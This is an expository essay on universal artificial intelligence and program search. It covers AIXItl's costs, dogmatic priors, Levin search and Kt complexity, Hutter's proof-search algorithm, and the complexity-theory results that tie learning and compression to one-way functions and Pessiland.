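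Before the first cycle, AIXItl checks whether each string of a chosen length is a valid proof of this kind. It keeps each program of at most l bits for which it finds a proof. In each cycle it runs each one for up to t steps and takes the action that comes with the highest estimate. If a program doesn't finish in time, its estimate counts as zero.

Hutter proves that AIXItl's estimate is always at least as high as that of any program that stays within the limits and has a short enough proof. So if a program of that size and speed can act intelligently and justify its actions with high, provable estimates, AIXItl does at least as well by this standard.

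There are about 2^l programs of up to l bits, and each may run for t steps, so a cycle takes on the order of 2^l × t steps. The best program alone would need only t steps, but all of them have to be run because we don't know which one is best.

Hibbard cites an estimate that the universe has performed at most 10^120 elementary operations. If l is 400 bits, the bound for a single cycle exceeds that. The search for proofs usually takes even longer, because a proof about a program tends to be much longer than the program. AIXItl also misses programs that act well but whose estimates can't be proved sound.

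Hutter's example of a message encrypted with RSA shows how much of the difficulty is computational. An RSA public key is the product of two large primes. The key determines the primes, which are enough to decrypt the message, so AIXI has all the information it needs and can decrypt it at once. A computable agent such as AIXItl would have to factor the key, which Hutter expects to take impractically long.

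Hutter says the theory reduces artificial intelligence to "(mere) computational questions", but he admits that this seems only to move the problem to a different level. The reduction also assumes that AIXI behaves well, which depends on the choice of universal machine.

### When AIXI never learns better

Suppose a different universal machine adds a third program of only five bits to the two-button example. Under this program, L still gives half a point, but a single press of R ends all reward forever. The third program now has about 96% of the weight, so trying R is never worth the risk, however many presses remain. L gives the same reward under all three programs, so pressing it never changes their weights, and AIXI never learns which program is true. If the 12-bit program is true, AIXI gets half the reward it could have had.

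Leike and Hutter prove that this can happen with any computable policy. For each policy, some universal machine makes AIXI follow it as long as AIXI expects the policy to earn more than some tiny amount of reward. They call the resulting weights a dogmatic prior. In one of their examples, AIXI has to predict bits and sticks to a policy that gets only a third of them right, which is worse than tossing a coin. If AIXI maximized only the next reward, it would predict well, because the possibility of later punishment would not affect its choices.

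A bad machine of this kind needn't be very different from an ordinary one. If the tiny amount is a thousandth of the maximum reward, any program written for the ordinary machine needs only about ten extra bits to run on the bad one. Ten bits hardly matter in pure prediction, but they can make AIXI choose badly for its whole lifetime. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it never takes the action that would show its mistake.

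Another of their machines makes every policy equally good for an agent with a fixed lifetime. It puts a random-looking code in front of each program, and the code scrambles the agent's actions before they reach the environment, so the agent's choices make no difference when averaged over all the codes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes another set of weights, the "Gödel prior", that stops AIXItl from taking any action.

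These results undermine the claims that AIXI is optimal. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has this property, because for any two policies that act differently at some point, some environment rewards the first policy's choice forever and punishes the second's. AIXI is also guaranteed the top score on the Legg–Hutter measure only if the measure and the agent use the same machine. On some machines, a policy of doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because every optimality result they examined for it is either trivial or dependent on the choice of machine.

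Extra exploration helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends methods such as Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks an environment at random according to the current weights and acts for a while as if it were the true one. But exploration can be dangerous. Leike and Hutter describe an agent called BayesExp whose average performance approaches the best possible, whichever universal machine is used. To achieve this, it must sometimes take actions that it expects to greatly reduce its reward. It could also meet the standard by falling into a trap, because even the best policy gets very little reward from there.

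AIXI is still used as a definition. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, call it "the universally intelligent agent".

### An agent outside its world

Hutter's agent and environment are separate machines that exchange only actions, observations and rewards, so neither can read or change the other's working memory. A physical agent is part of the world it is trying to predict, so its surroundings can damage its memory or switch it off. AIXI also can't exactly model a world that contains another AIXI, because its hypotheses are all programs and no program can compute AIXI.

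The main reply is that AIXI only needs to predict the observations and rewards that will follow its actions. A program can describe a world in which walking off a cliff ends all reward, and AIXI gives that program some weight. Hutter similarly argues that a robot has a reason to look after itself because faults reduce its reward. But a robot that must learn about flat batteries from experience may stop working before it has learned anything. Hutter therefore accepts that it would need some built-in abilities, much as animals have reflexes and protected childhoods.

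This answers the objection for damage that shows up as lost reward. It is less convincing for damage to the agent's reasoning, because the formula assumes that the agent will keep choosing the best action in every later cycle. AIXI could represent a future fault in its reasoning only indirectly, as a change in how the world responds to its actions.

### A version that ran

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) built what they described as the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, sampled possible futures rather than considering all of them, spending more effort on the promising ones. It also replaced the set of all programs with prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit from the most recent bits.

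A small suffix tree might predict that the next bit after a 1 is probably 0, while its prediction after a 0 depends on the bit before that 0. There are 458,330 trees that use at most the previous five bits, and the number grows very rapidly as that limit increases. Even so, context tree weighting computes the weighted average of all their predictions exactly. The trees share so many parts that the work for each bit grows only in proportion to the limit. The amount of computation needed to consider every hypothesis therefore depends on how the hypotheses are related as well as on how many there are.

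The agent started without the rules of any game and came close to the best possible play in eight small ones. These are five of them:

| Game | Cycles of experience | Search time per action |
|---|---|---|
| Find cheese in a maze, seeing only the nearby walls | 2,500 | 0.5 seconds |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a slightly predictable opponent | 10,000 | 2.5 seconds |
| Choose between two doors, one hiding a tiger, after listening for it | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
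| Noughts and crosses against an opponent who moves at random | 500,000 | 4.1 seconds |
| Poker with a deck of three cards | 5,000,000 | 0.1 seconds |

The agent also learned to play a version of Pacman where it could see only its immediate surroundings. It avoided walls, looked for food and ran away from ghosts, but it didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Veness and colleagues had to make the agent try random actions during learning, because working out the value of exploration as AIXI does would have taken too much computation.

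The agent avoided the 2^l computation needed to search all programs by considering only suffix trees, which are a tiny part of that space. The trees in these experiments used at most the previous 96 bits to predict the next one. If a sequence has a 1 after every 200 zeros, those 96 bits are often all zeros, so such a tree can't predict when the next 1 is due, although a very short program can count to 200. Veness and colleagues say it would be unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real images or sound.

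## Searching all programs in order: Levin's method and its cost

AIXItl has to run every program up to a length limit because nobody knows in advance which one is best. In 1973 Leonid Levin published a more efficient way to search all programs, for problems whose answers can be tested quickly. Levin search runs all programs in parallel, gives each a share of the time that halves with every extra bit of program length, and stops as soon as one outputs an answer that passes the test.

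In an inversion problem, we are given a value x and a function f that is quick to compute, and we have to find a y for which f(y) = x. Factoring an RSA key is an example, because multiplying its two prime factors is quick. Finding a proof is another, since a computer can quickly check whether a string of symbols is a valid proof of a given theorem.

In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin (2022) recalls that Kolmogorov found the method's optimality too abstract and preferred another of Levin's results from that time. Levin published both after he got into trouble with the communist authorities and friends urged him to publish while he still could.

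### The search in phases

No computer can run infinitely many programs at once, so a practical version works in phases. Schaul and Schmidhuber, in *Towards Practical Universal Search*, give it in a few lines. In phase k, the search does the following:

1. It takes each program of k bits or fewer in turn.
2. It runs a program of ℓ bits for at most 2^(k−ℓ) steps, including the time to test any answer.
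3. If the answer passes the test, the search stops. Otherwise it moves on to the next program.
4. When every program has had its turn, phase k+1 begins.

These are the numbers of steps that each program gets in the first four phases:

| Phase | 1-bit program | 2-bit program | 3-bit program | 4-bit program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | – | – |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | – |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

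A program that never halts uses up only its own time allowance, so the search can't get stuck on it. The search must test each output, because a program can output anything and its length doesn't indicate whether the output is right.

### How long the search takes

Suppose a program of ℓ bits finds and checks a correct answer in t steps. It gets 2^(k−ℓ) steps in phase k, so the search succeeds by the first phase in which 2^(k−ℓ) is at least t. The allowance doubles each phase, so in that phase it is less than 2t, and therefore 2^k is less than 2 × 2^ℓ × t.

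As in Solomonoff's theory, no program is the beginning of another, so the weights 2^(−ℓ) add up to at most one. Phase k therefore takes at most 2^k steps, and all the earlier phases together take less than that. So

total time < 4 × 2^ℓ × t.

The factor of 4 comes from restarting every program in each phase and from giving the successful one more time than it needs. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes the version that actually runs every program in parallel, which takes at most 2^ℓ × t steps.

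The factor 2^ℓ doesn't depend on x. If some 1,000-bit program factors n-digit numbers in n³ steps, then Levin search also factors them in at most about 10^301 × n³ steps, even if nobody has ever seen that program.

The bound also applies to cleverer search methods, because each of them is a program on the list. Hutter uses this to compare two schedules. The cruder one gives the first program every second step, the second program every second remaining step, and so on. It runs the better schedule as one of its programs, so it can be slower only by a constant factor. A method that learns from experience is also on the list, but if its code is a million bits long, the factor is 2^1,000,000.

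### Kt complexity

The logarithm of 2^ℓ × t is ℓ + log2 t. The Kt complexity of an answer y is the smallest value of this sum over all the programs that produce y from x:

Kt(y | x) = min [ℓ(p) + log2 t].

Here t again includes the time to check the answer. In about 2^k steps, the search tries every answer whose Kt is at most k, so it tries answers in order of Kt rather than length.

Suppose a puzzle has two right answers: a string of 1,000 bits that looks like coin tosses, and "01" repeated until it fills a million bits. A search that tries all strings in order of length would reach the 1,000-bit answer first. The shortest program that prints that answer is about 1,000 bits long, so the answer's Kt is a little over 1,000. A program of perhaps 300 bits can print the million-bit answer in about two million steps, which gives a Kt of about 321. Levin search therefore finds the million-bit answer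 first, more than 2^600 times sooner than it would find theshorter one. Levin makes the same point about proofs, saying that the shorter of two proofs may be far harder to find.

Kt trades program length against running time. Sun, Glasmachers and colleagues point out in *Frontier Search* that a program m bits shorter than another can run 2^m times longer and have the same Kt. For example, a 20-bit program that takes a billion steps has about the same Kt as a 40-bit program that takes 1,000. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Kt is computable, because a computer can stop any program that has run too long to lower the value.

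Levin likes the measure because it applies to single problems, such as finding a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and not just to finding proofs in general. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, similarly defines a task's difficulty as the logarithm of the number of steps needed to find an acceptable policy, including the steps spent trying and verifying candidates. But he argues that the difficulty of one instance makes sense only relative to a larger task, because a program for a single instance can contain the answer.

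In a footnote to *Notes for Miscellaneous Lectures*, Levin allows the program to use a library or the Internet. In the Fermat example, if the library holds a proof of the theorem, a short program can fetch it, so Kt is small. Kt therefore measures the difficulty for a searcher who has access to particular information.

### Forty bits and a hundred

Suppose the program we need takes 1,000 steps, including the check. The cost of the search then depends on the program's length as follows:

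| Length of program | Steps | At 10^12 steps a second | At 10^18 steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 10^15 | 18 minutes | 0.001 seconds |
| 50 bits | 10^18 | 13 days | 1 second |
| 60 bits | 10^21 | 36 years | 19 minutes |
| 80 bits | 10^27 | 38 million years | 38 years |
| 100 bits | 10^33 | 40 trillion years | 40 million years |

A computer a million times faster can handle programs only 20 bits longer. Fifty bits is about six typed characters, and Schaul and Schmidhuber say it may seem improbable that the fastest program for a real problem would be that short in a general-purpose language.

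The Solomonoff predictor loses at most 100 bits while it learns a regularity that has a 100-bit program. Levin search may need 10^33 steps to find that program, even if the program is fast. Levin notes that finding a short, fast program for some data is an inversion problem, because a computer can run a candidate and compare its output with the data. Levin search is therefore a computable way to look for the patterns that Solomonoff's formula weights, but it takes time exponential in the program's length.

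Each wasted bit doubles that time. If the programming language puts a needless 10-bit marker at the end of every program, the 18 minutes in the first row become 13 days. The choice of universal machine therefore matters far more here than for prediction. A 1,000-bit interpreter adds at most 1,000 bits to the Solomonoff predictor's loss, but it multiplies the bound on Levin's search time by 10^301. A better schedule can't avoid this slowdown in general. Trevisan (2010) notes in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory* that no universal search can make the slowdown grow only polynomially with program length unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve.

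### Hutter's search through proofs

Levin search spends nearly all its time on useless programs until the useful one finishes, so it takes many times as long as running the useful program alone. Hutter's algorithm avoids this by looking for a proof that a program is correct and fast, then spending most of its time on that program.

The algorithm starts with any program that computes the right function, however slowly, or with a formal specification of the function. It then does three things at once:

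- It spends 10% of its time going through the proofs in a formal system. Some proofs establish that a program p always gives the same output as the original and that a formula t gives an upper limit on its running time. Whenever the algorithm finds one, it adds p and t to a list.
- It spends another 10% working out these limits for the input x and picking the program with the lowest one.
- It spends the remaining 80% running the program that is currently the best. It runs it for 1 step, then starts again and runs it for 2 steps, then 4, then 8, and switches to a better program at the next restart if one has turned up. When a run finishes, the algorithm outputs the result.

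Every program on the list comes with a proof, so nobody has to check the output. The method therefore works for problems that don't suit Levin search, such as matrix multiplication, where Hutter knew of no way to check an answer faster than by computing it. The school method takes about 2n³ steps to multiply two n × n matrices. Volker Strassen's method takes a constant times n^2.81, which is fewer when n is large. Given only the school method, Hutter's algorithm would eventually find a program as good as Strassen's.

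For any program with the required proof, the algorithm's running time is at most

5 × t(x) + d × (time to compute t(x)) + c.

The factor of 5 arises because repeated doubling can bring the total number of steps to 4 × t(x), and those steps get only 80% of the time, so they take 5 × t(x). The constant c covers the time spent finding the proof. There are about 2^ℓ possible proofs of ℓ bits, so c is roughly 80 × 2^ℓ times the work of checking a proof, which grows with ℓ². This time is added to the running time instead of multiplying it, because one proof covers every input. The algorithm can also keep its list of programs and skip the search on later inputs.

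The constant c is still far too large for the method to be practical. A 400-bit proof would be about 50 typed characters long, which is very short for a formal proof about a program. Even so, c would be more than 10^122, which exceeds the estimated 10^120 operations in the entire history of the universe. With a 400-bit proof, Hutter's algorithm has a better bound than a Levin search for a 100-bit program only if the program itself runs for more than 2^300 steps, or about 10^90.

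Hutter calls the bounds on his constants "tremendous" and hopes that better theorem provers could reduce them. The constant d also grows exponentially with the combined length of the program and the formula for its time limit. This matters little if the limit is quick to compute. But for some programs the only known way to find the running time is to run them, and d then multiplies the running time much as 2^ℓ does in Levin search.

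Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of ever faster and longer ones. Hutter's algorithm avoids this difficulty by considering only programs that have the required proof, which gives it a definite target. It also adds only a fixed amount of code to the program it starts from. Given the shortest program that provably computes a function, it produces one that is almost as short and, apart from the constants, as fast as any with the required proof. However, the formal system can't prove the resulting program correct, because such a proof would also prove the system's own consistency, and Gödel showed that the system can't do that.

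*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) combines the three activities into a single loop. The time budget T doubles each round. In each round, the search writes out the proofs of up to log2 T bits and runs the program with the lowest proven time limit for up to T steps. Chedid's bound is t(x) times a factor that grows with the square of the proof's length, with no added constant. For a 400-bit proof, the factor would be on the order of 160,000.

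The apparent huge improvement on 10^122 depends on the search finishing by the time T reaches t(x). A 400-bit proof doesn't come up until T reaches 2^400, so the exponential wait remains for every input that the program can solve in fewer steps. For larger inputs, Hutter's constant also makes little difference, and his factor is 5. The variation therefore simplifies the algorithm without making it faster.

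### Levin's case for small constants

Despite these numbers, Levin argues in his 2021 talk and the 2022 paper based on it that a universal search need not carry an enormous constant. His evidence is the human brain. Insects solve some very complex problems more efficiently than engineers can, but evolution trained their ancestors on those problems. Human brains evolved for jumping in trees, yet people have proved Fermat's Last Theorem and predicted the Higgs boson. Because mathematics is so diverse and keeps changing, Levin infers that people have a method of guessing that is both quite universal and quite efficient. If so, the constants can't be astronomical for every universal method.

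Such a method would need a very "pure" universal machine, one that hardly ever makes a program longer than necessary. Levin suspects that the brain contains one, because people largely agree on which ideas are neat and which are cumbersome, but he admits that this is just a feeling.

He also has a precedent for doubting common opinion about how hard a problem is. Kolmogorov once challenged the mathematicians in his seminar over the belief that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps. Anatoly Karatsuba soon found a faster method.

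Levin turns his suspicion into a precise question about 3-colouring, the problem of giving each point of a network one of three colours so that no two linked points have the same colour. The problem is complete, meaning that every other inversion problem can be translated into it. Levin asks whether for every 3-colouring algorithm there is another that is ten times faster on some infinite set of networks, or whether there is a "perfect" algorithm for which no other is ten times faster on any infinite set. The number ten is arbitrary. The definition of time has to rule out fake gains, such as packing more work into each step or leaving out the final check. Levin writes in his lecture notes that nothing is known about the constants.

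Hutter's factor of 5 applies only to rival programs that have a proof of correctness and a time limit that is quick to compute, so it doesn't answer Levin's question, which covers all rivals.

Even a "perfect" algorithm might be of no practical use. The definition allows other algorithms to outperform it by any margin on any finite number of networks, and only finitely many networks are small enough to ever come up in practice. Hutter's algorithm has the same defect: its factor is small, but its constant is too large for any practical input. A positive answer would show that small factors are possible in the limit, but Levin's argument about brains depends on their being small for problems of ordinary size.

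### A pure machine or a well-stocked one?

The brain argument also has a rival explanation. People may search quickly because they know a lot rather than because their guessing wastes few bits. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, agree that Levin's constant can be "astronomically large" and work out how far past data can reduce it. They prove that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the information that the data share with the solution, so each relevant bit can halve the search time.

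The 100-bit program in the table takes 10^33 steps to find. If a searcher already knows 60 of those bits from experience, it has only 40 left to find, which takes 10^15 steps, or 18 minutes at a trillion steps a second. Its method is ordinary and its speed comes from those 60 bits of relevant knowledge, but an observer could easily conclude that it had a very efficient universal method.

An experiment by Schmidhuber shows such an effect on a small scale. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Schmidhuber reports in *Bias-Optimal Incremental Problem Solving* that a week of searching for programs from scratch solved the puzzle only for up to three disks. After the system had first learned an easier task that also needed a program that calls itself, it found a general solution within days. Learning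 the easier task first sped up the search about 1,000 times, equivalent to shortening the program by about ten bits. Both searches used the same programming language, except for two instructions that Schmidhuber added for the easier task.

Levin anticipates part of this objection. He grants that great discoveries are the collective work of many people who have read a huge number of papers, but replies that the computers of the time could search all those papers too. However, the search would still have to find the useful items in them. It takes 30 bits to pick out one arbitrary item from a billion, and a search that has to guess those bits may take a billion times as long. A mathematician's training makes the useful items quicker to reach, which amounts to giving them shorter codes.

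Shorter codes for some programs mean longer codes for others, because the weights can't add up to more than one. Schaul and Schmidhuber describe an unresolvable trade-off in which a more general language means a bigger slowdown. They tested a highly specialised language on puzzles that ask whether any setting of 250 yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions. Its only "programs" were two existing solvers. One is fast but runs forever if no setting works, and the other is slower but handles both cases. The search gave a third of its time to the slower solver and the rest to runs of the fast one from different random starting points. By construction, it was never more than three times slower than the better of the two. A constant of 3 is very small, but this search can only run those two solvers.

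No machine can therefore encode every program in few bits. Even on a machine that wasted no bits, reaching a program that contains 100 bits of new information would take 2^100 times that program's running time. For Levin's argument to work, the problems that people solve must also have solutions that are short in the brain's own language. People's agreement about what is neat is some evidence that they share a language, but it doesn't show whether that language is compact in general or only for the kinds of ideas that people have evolved and studied to handle.

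Specialised knowledge can't be the whole explanation either, because someone had to discover each piece of it first. Chedid points to a 1985 proposal by Solomonoff, in which a searcher stores its solutions and builds new programs largely out of references to them. This could turn one long search into several short ones. Finding 99 bits at once multiplies the running time by about 6 × 10^29, but finding them in three lots of 33 multiplies it by only about 26 billion. The saving depends on having a test for each part. If the searcher can test only the complete answer, it has to guess all 99 bits together.

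Two correct digits out of three don't open a combination lock. People aren't especially good at guessing random passwords or decrypting messages without the key, although both are inversion problems. Levin could reply that no other method does well on them either, so the failure doesn't count against a universal guesser. That reply assumes that these problems are hard for every program, not just the ones people have tried.

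## What complexity theory says about finding short programs

The assumption that passwords and encrypted messages are hard for every program to crack belongs to complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. A problem is in the class P if some program always solves it in a number of steps that is at most a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. Theorists call such a program efficient. A problem is in NP if an efficient program can check a proposed answer. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient program for it would give an efficient program for every problem in NP. In October 2026, when *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* surveyed the field, it was still unknown whether P and NP are the same class.

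These definitions concern the worst case, so an efficient program has to succeed on every input. A problem that is hard in the worst case can still be easy on average, meaning on most inputs from some random source. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) gives the example of a random list of 1,000n conditions on n yes-or-no variables, where each condition mentions three of the variables. Almost certainly, no setting of the variables meets all the conditions, so a program that always answers "impossible" without reading the list is nearly always right.

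### A time limit makes the problem computable

Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, but a version with a time limit is computable. The time-bounded complexity K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps. A computer can find it by running programs for t steps each, shortest first, until one prints x, though this may take exponentially many trials.

MINKT is the problem of deciding whether any program of at most s bits prints x within t steps. It is in NP, because anyone can check a proposed program by running it. If P equals NP, there is an efficient way to find the shortest fast program for any data, and the exponential running time of Levin's method is unnecessary. If P and NP differ, MINKT may or may not be hard, because nobody has proved that it is NP-hard.

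### Data that no efficient learner can predict

Cryptography gives the strongest reason to think that finding short, fast programs is infeasible. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert on typical outputs. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate, although a quantum computer could factor the product. Other candidates rely on lattice problems. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P and NP differ, because checking a proposed inverse is easy.

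Cryptographers can build a pseudorandom function from any one-way function. A pseudorandom function is a fast program f that takes a secret key u and an input x and outputs one bit. No efficient test can distinguish a sealed box that computes f with a random key from one that tosses a coin for each new input and reuses the result if that input is repeated.

So no efficient learner can predict f. Suppose an efficient learner could see 10,000 inputs with f's outputs and then predict f's outputs for new inputs correctly 60% of the time. We could train it on the sealed box's outputs instead and ask for 1,000 predictions on new inputs. About 600 would be right if the box computes f, but only about 500 if it tosses coins, because earlier tosses carry no information about new ones. The learner would give us an efficient way to tell the boxes apart, which contradicts the definition of f. The same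 argument rules out much smaller advantages, even if the learner can choose which inputs to see.

Yet these data have a short, fast generator. Suppose the code for f takes 5,000 bits and the key 128, and the data are the outputs for inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on. The Solomonoff predictor loses at most about 5,128 bits over the whole sequence, so it makes very few bad forecasts in a million outputs. An efficient learner still predicts no better than chance. A few thousand examples contain enough information to identify the key, but there are about 3 × 10^38 keys to try.

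The survey points out that the success of machine learning doesn't contradict this result. To contradict it, a learner would have to be guaranteed to work on every rule that a small circuit can compute. Practical methods aren't known to have that guarantee or to break standard cryptography.

### Why cryptography depends on the hardness of compression

Liu and Pass prove that the connection also runs the other way. For every polynomial time limit t(n) of at least (1+ε)n steps, where ε is any positive constant, these two statements are equivalent:

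- One-way functions exist.
- K^t is mildly hard on average. That is, there is a polynomial p such that every efficient randomised algorithm fails to compute K^t for at least a fraction 1/p(n) of the n-bit strings, for all large enough n.

Mild hardness is the right standard because most strings barely compress, so guessing that a string's complexity equals its length is nearly always close. The difficulty lies in recognising the rare strings that have a pattern. Liu and Pass show that if K^t is mildly hard, no efficient algorithm can approximate it even slightly more reliably than this trivial guess does.

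The proof that the hardness of K^t gives a one-way function uses a function that takes a length ℓ and a string of bits, runs the first ℓ bits as a program for t steps, and returns ℓ together with the output. Inverting it means finding a program of length ℓ that prints a given string within t steps. Anyone who could do this reliably could find the shortest such program by trying each length in turn. Random programs print some strings more often than others, but every n-bit string has a program only slightly longer than itself, so each is printed often enough that an inverter that failed on many of them would not be reliable.

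The other direction starts from a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a random one. Its outputs have short programs, made up of the generator's code and the seed, but most random strings don't. An algorithm that computes K^t could therefore distinguish the outputs from random strings. However, an algorithm that works on most strings might fail on these outputs, which are normally a tiny fraction of all strings. Liu and Pass solve this with a generator that adds only a few bits to its seed and loses little of the seed's randomness. Its outputs are common enough that an algorithm with few errors has to get many of them right.

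The theorem also bears directly on Solomonoff's predictor. In 1990, Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin proved that one-way functions exist exactly when "universal extrapolation" is infeasible. Universal extrapolation means continuing a sequence with the same probabilities as the fast random program that produced its beginning.

A function can read random bits as a program, run it for a limited time and keep only the first half of the output. If there are no one-way functions, an efficient algorithm can invert this function, and by a theorem of Impagliazzo and Michael Luby it can pick nearly at random among all the inputs that produce the observed data. This amounts to drawing a program that matches the data, with shorter programs more likely, as in Solomonoff's prior. Running that program further gives a forecast. So a time-limited version of what Hibbard called "an algorithm for intelligence"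 is feasible on typical data exactly when ordinary secret-key cryptography is impossible.

### Hirahara's theorem on learning programs

The existence of one-way functions is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, so theorists would like to show that learning is hard using only the weaker one. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, does so for learners that must find a short program. The problem's input is a number s and a circuit that generates random examples. Each example has an n-bit string x and a one-bit label. Hirahara proves that it is NP-hard, under randomised translations between problems, to tell these two cases apart:

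- Some polynomial-time program of s bits gives the right label for every example.
- No program of up to s × n^ε bits, however long it runs, is right with a probability of more than 1/2 + 2^(−n^(1−δ)).

Here δ is any positive constant, and ε shrinks very slowly as n grows. The second case allows programs many times longer than the first case does, and they still do hardly better than random guessing. Ker-I Ko had raised the question in 1991 and shown that most of the usual proof techniques could not settle it.

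The rule in the first case selects certain bits of x and outputs whether the number of ones among them is odd. Hirahara notes that a consistent rule is easy to find by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations. Writing the rule out takes n bits, one for each position, to record whether that position is included. Deciding whether a much shorter program would do the same job is NP-hard.

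A learner that accepts the n-bit rule can therefore predict well without solving the hard problem. But it needs more data, because the number of examples needed to guarantee accuracy grows with the length of the rules the learner considers. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) likewise uses NP-hardness to show that efficient learning can require more examples than learning with unlimited computation.

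Nobody has proved that learning is NP-hard when the learner may output any fast rule, however long. Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao showed that a common type of proof can't establish this unless a widely believed conjecture about complexity classes is false. Similar gaps remain for compression. Hirahara proves that finding the shortest time-limited program for a string is NP-hard when some of the string's bits are left blank, but the proof doesn't cover complete strings. According to one account Hirahara cites, Levin delayed his paper on NP-completeness because he hoped to prove that a related problem, finding the smallest circuit for a function, is NP-complete.

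### Pessiland, where learning would be easy

In 1995, Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, according to how hard NP problems turn out to be and what cryptography they allow. In Heuristica, they are hard only on rare inputs. In Pessiland, they are hard on typical inputs, but there are still no one-way functions. The consequences for learning are as follows:

| World | Typical NP problems | One-way functions | Learning from typical data |
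|---|---|---|---|
| P = NP | Easy | None | Easy |
| Heuristica | Easy | None | Easy |
| Pessiland | Some are hard | None | Easy |
| Worlds with cryptography | Some are hard | Exist | Infeasible for some data |

Impagliazzo gave Pessiland its name because it has neither secure codes nor fast solutions to hard problems. Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima proposed calling it "Learnabilica" in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (2023). *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2026) explains that a learner in Pessiland has efficient algorithms that work on average for many tasks. It can learn rules from labelled examples, including noisy ones, learn the probability distribution behind its data, and follow a source that changes over time.

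If we live in Pessiland, a machine could efficiently find good predictive programs for typical data and still fail at some typical planning or design problems that we expect an intelligent machine to solve. Nobody knows whether this combination is possible. The October 2026 survey lists it as an open question whether an efficient method for estimating K^t would make NP problems easy, even on average.

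Hirahara and Nanashima's 2026 paper greatly narrows the room for Pessiland. It concerns the task of estimating the length of the shortest program that labels nearly all examples correctly. The results depend on a number ℓ, which is roughly how many bits of help a generator needs to produce the examples. For large ℓ, they prove that:

- NP is hard on average exactly when this length is hard to estimate on average to within a factor slightly smaller than ℓ, written ℓ^(1−o(1)).
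- One-way functions exist exactly when it is hard to estimate on average to within a factor of C × ℓ, where C is a sufficiently large constant.

Pessiland exists only if the task changes from hard to easy between these two factors. Hirahara and Nanashima think this makes Pessiland very unlikely, but their method probably can't close the gap between the factors, because the NP-hardness result it relies on is already about as strong as it can be unless another standard conjecture fails.

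### Searching by score alone

The learners in these theorems may analyse their data in any way, but many program searches use the data only to score candidates. In *The program is still there*, Silva (2026) proves a lower bound for searches of this second kind without relying on any unproved assumption. He counts Levin search, evolutionary methods and simulated annealing among them.

Silva treats a program as a list of fields, such as which operation to perform at each step. The search starts from a poor program, and its only feedback is how much of the target each candidate reproduces. A group of fields is coupled if changing only some of them never affects the score but some change to all of them improves it. The coupling width κ is the size of the largest such group. For example, a combination lock with three wrong dials has a coupling width of three.

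If each field has d possible values, there are (d−1)^κ ways to change all κ coupled fields. Until the search tries a combination that improves the score, every result looks the same. In the worst case, it tries the improving combination last. Silva's catalogue has 53 operations plus one that does nothing, so d is 54. With five coupled operations and one improving combination, a search without randomness may have to score 53^5 candidates, or 418,195,493. Randomness reduces this by at most a constant factor.

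The number of possible programs doesn't determine this cost. Silva describes a class of problems with k two-way choices that fall into coupled groups of size κ. With 20 choices, there are always 1,048,576 candidates, but the average number that the best possible search must score varies enormously:

| Coupling width | Candidates scored on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11 |
| 5 | 63 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 524,289 |

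When the width is 1, the score shows whether each choice is right, so the search can fix them one at a time, but at a width of 20 the search is no better than guessing.

An algorithm that reads the data can avoid a long search altogether. In another of Silva's classes, each loop step doubles a number and subtracts either 0 or 1, so the choices spell out a hidden binary number. Every wrong program scores zero, so with 50 choices, a search by score has to test about 5.6 × 10^14 candidates on average. But an algorithm that reads the first output term can recover the hidden number with a few arithmetic operations per choice.

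### The price of built-in knowledge

A searcher can also use what it knows to rewrite a problem so that fewer fields are coupled. Silva proves a conservation law for this exchange. For his catalogue of operations, it is

bits of added structure + log2(candidates left to score) ≥ 0.995 × K(s) − O(log N),

where s is the target sequence, N is its length and K(s) is its Kolmogorov complexity. The added structure is measured by the length of the shortest program that describes the rewriting. Each bit of structure can therefore at most halve the remaining search, much as Achille and Soatto found for relevant bits of past data. With no added structure and a growing catalogue, the bound approaches 2^K(s), the factor in Levin's upper bound.

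The law holds only under these conditions:

- The rewriting is of polynomial size. It preserves the scores, the coupling structure and the single improving answer, and adds no other.
- The score shows only whether a candidate reproduces the whole target exactly.
- Only one program generates the target, and describing it takes as many bits as picking one candidate from the whole space.
- The program's control structure and its choice of registers take only about log N bits to describe.

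Under these conditions, the problem has one correct program, chosen at random, and gives no credit for partial success, so it isn't surprising that the program can be found only by trying candidates and using hints. The law limits how much a hint can help. Most practical problems, however, have several acceptable programs or give some credit for partial success. Silva leaves open whether the law still holds when a problem is rewritten in a way that creates additional right answers.

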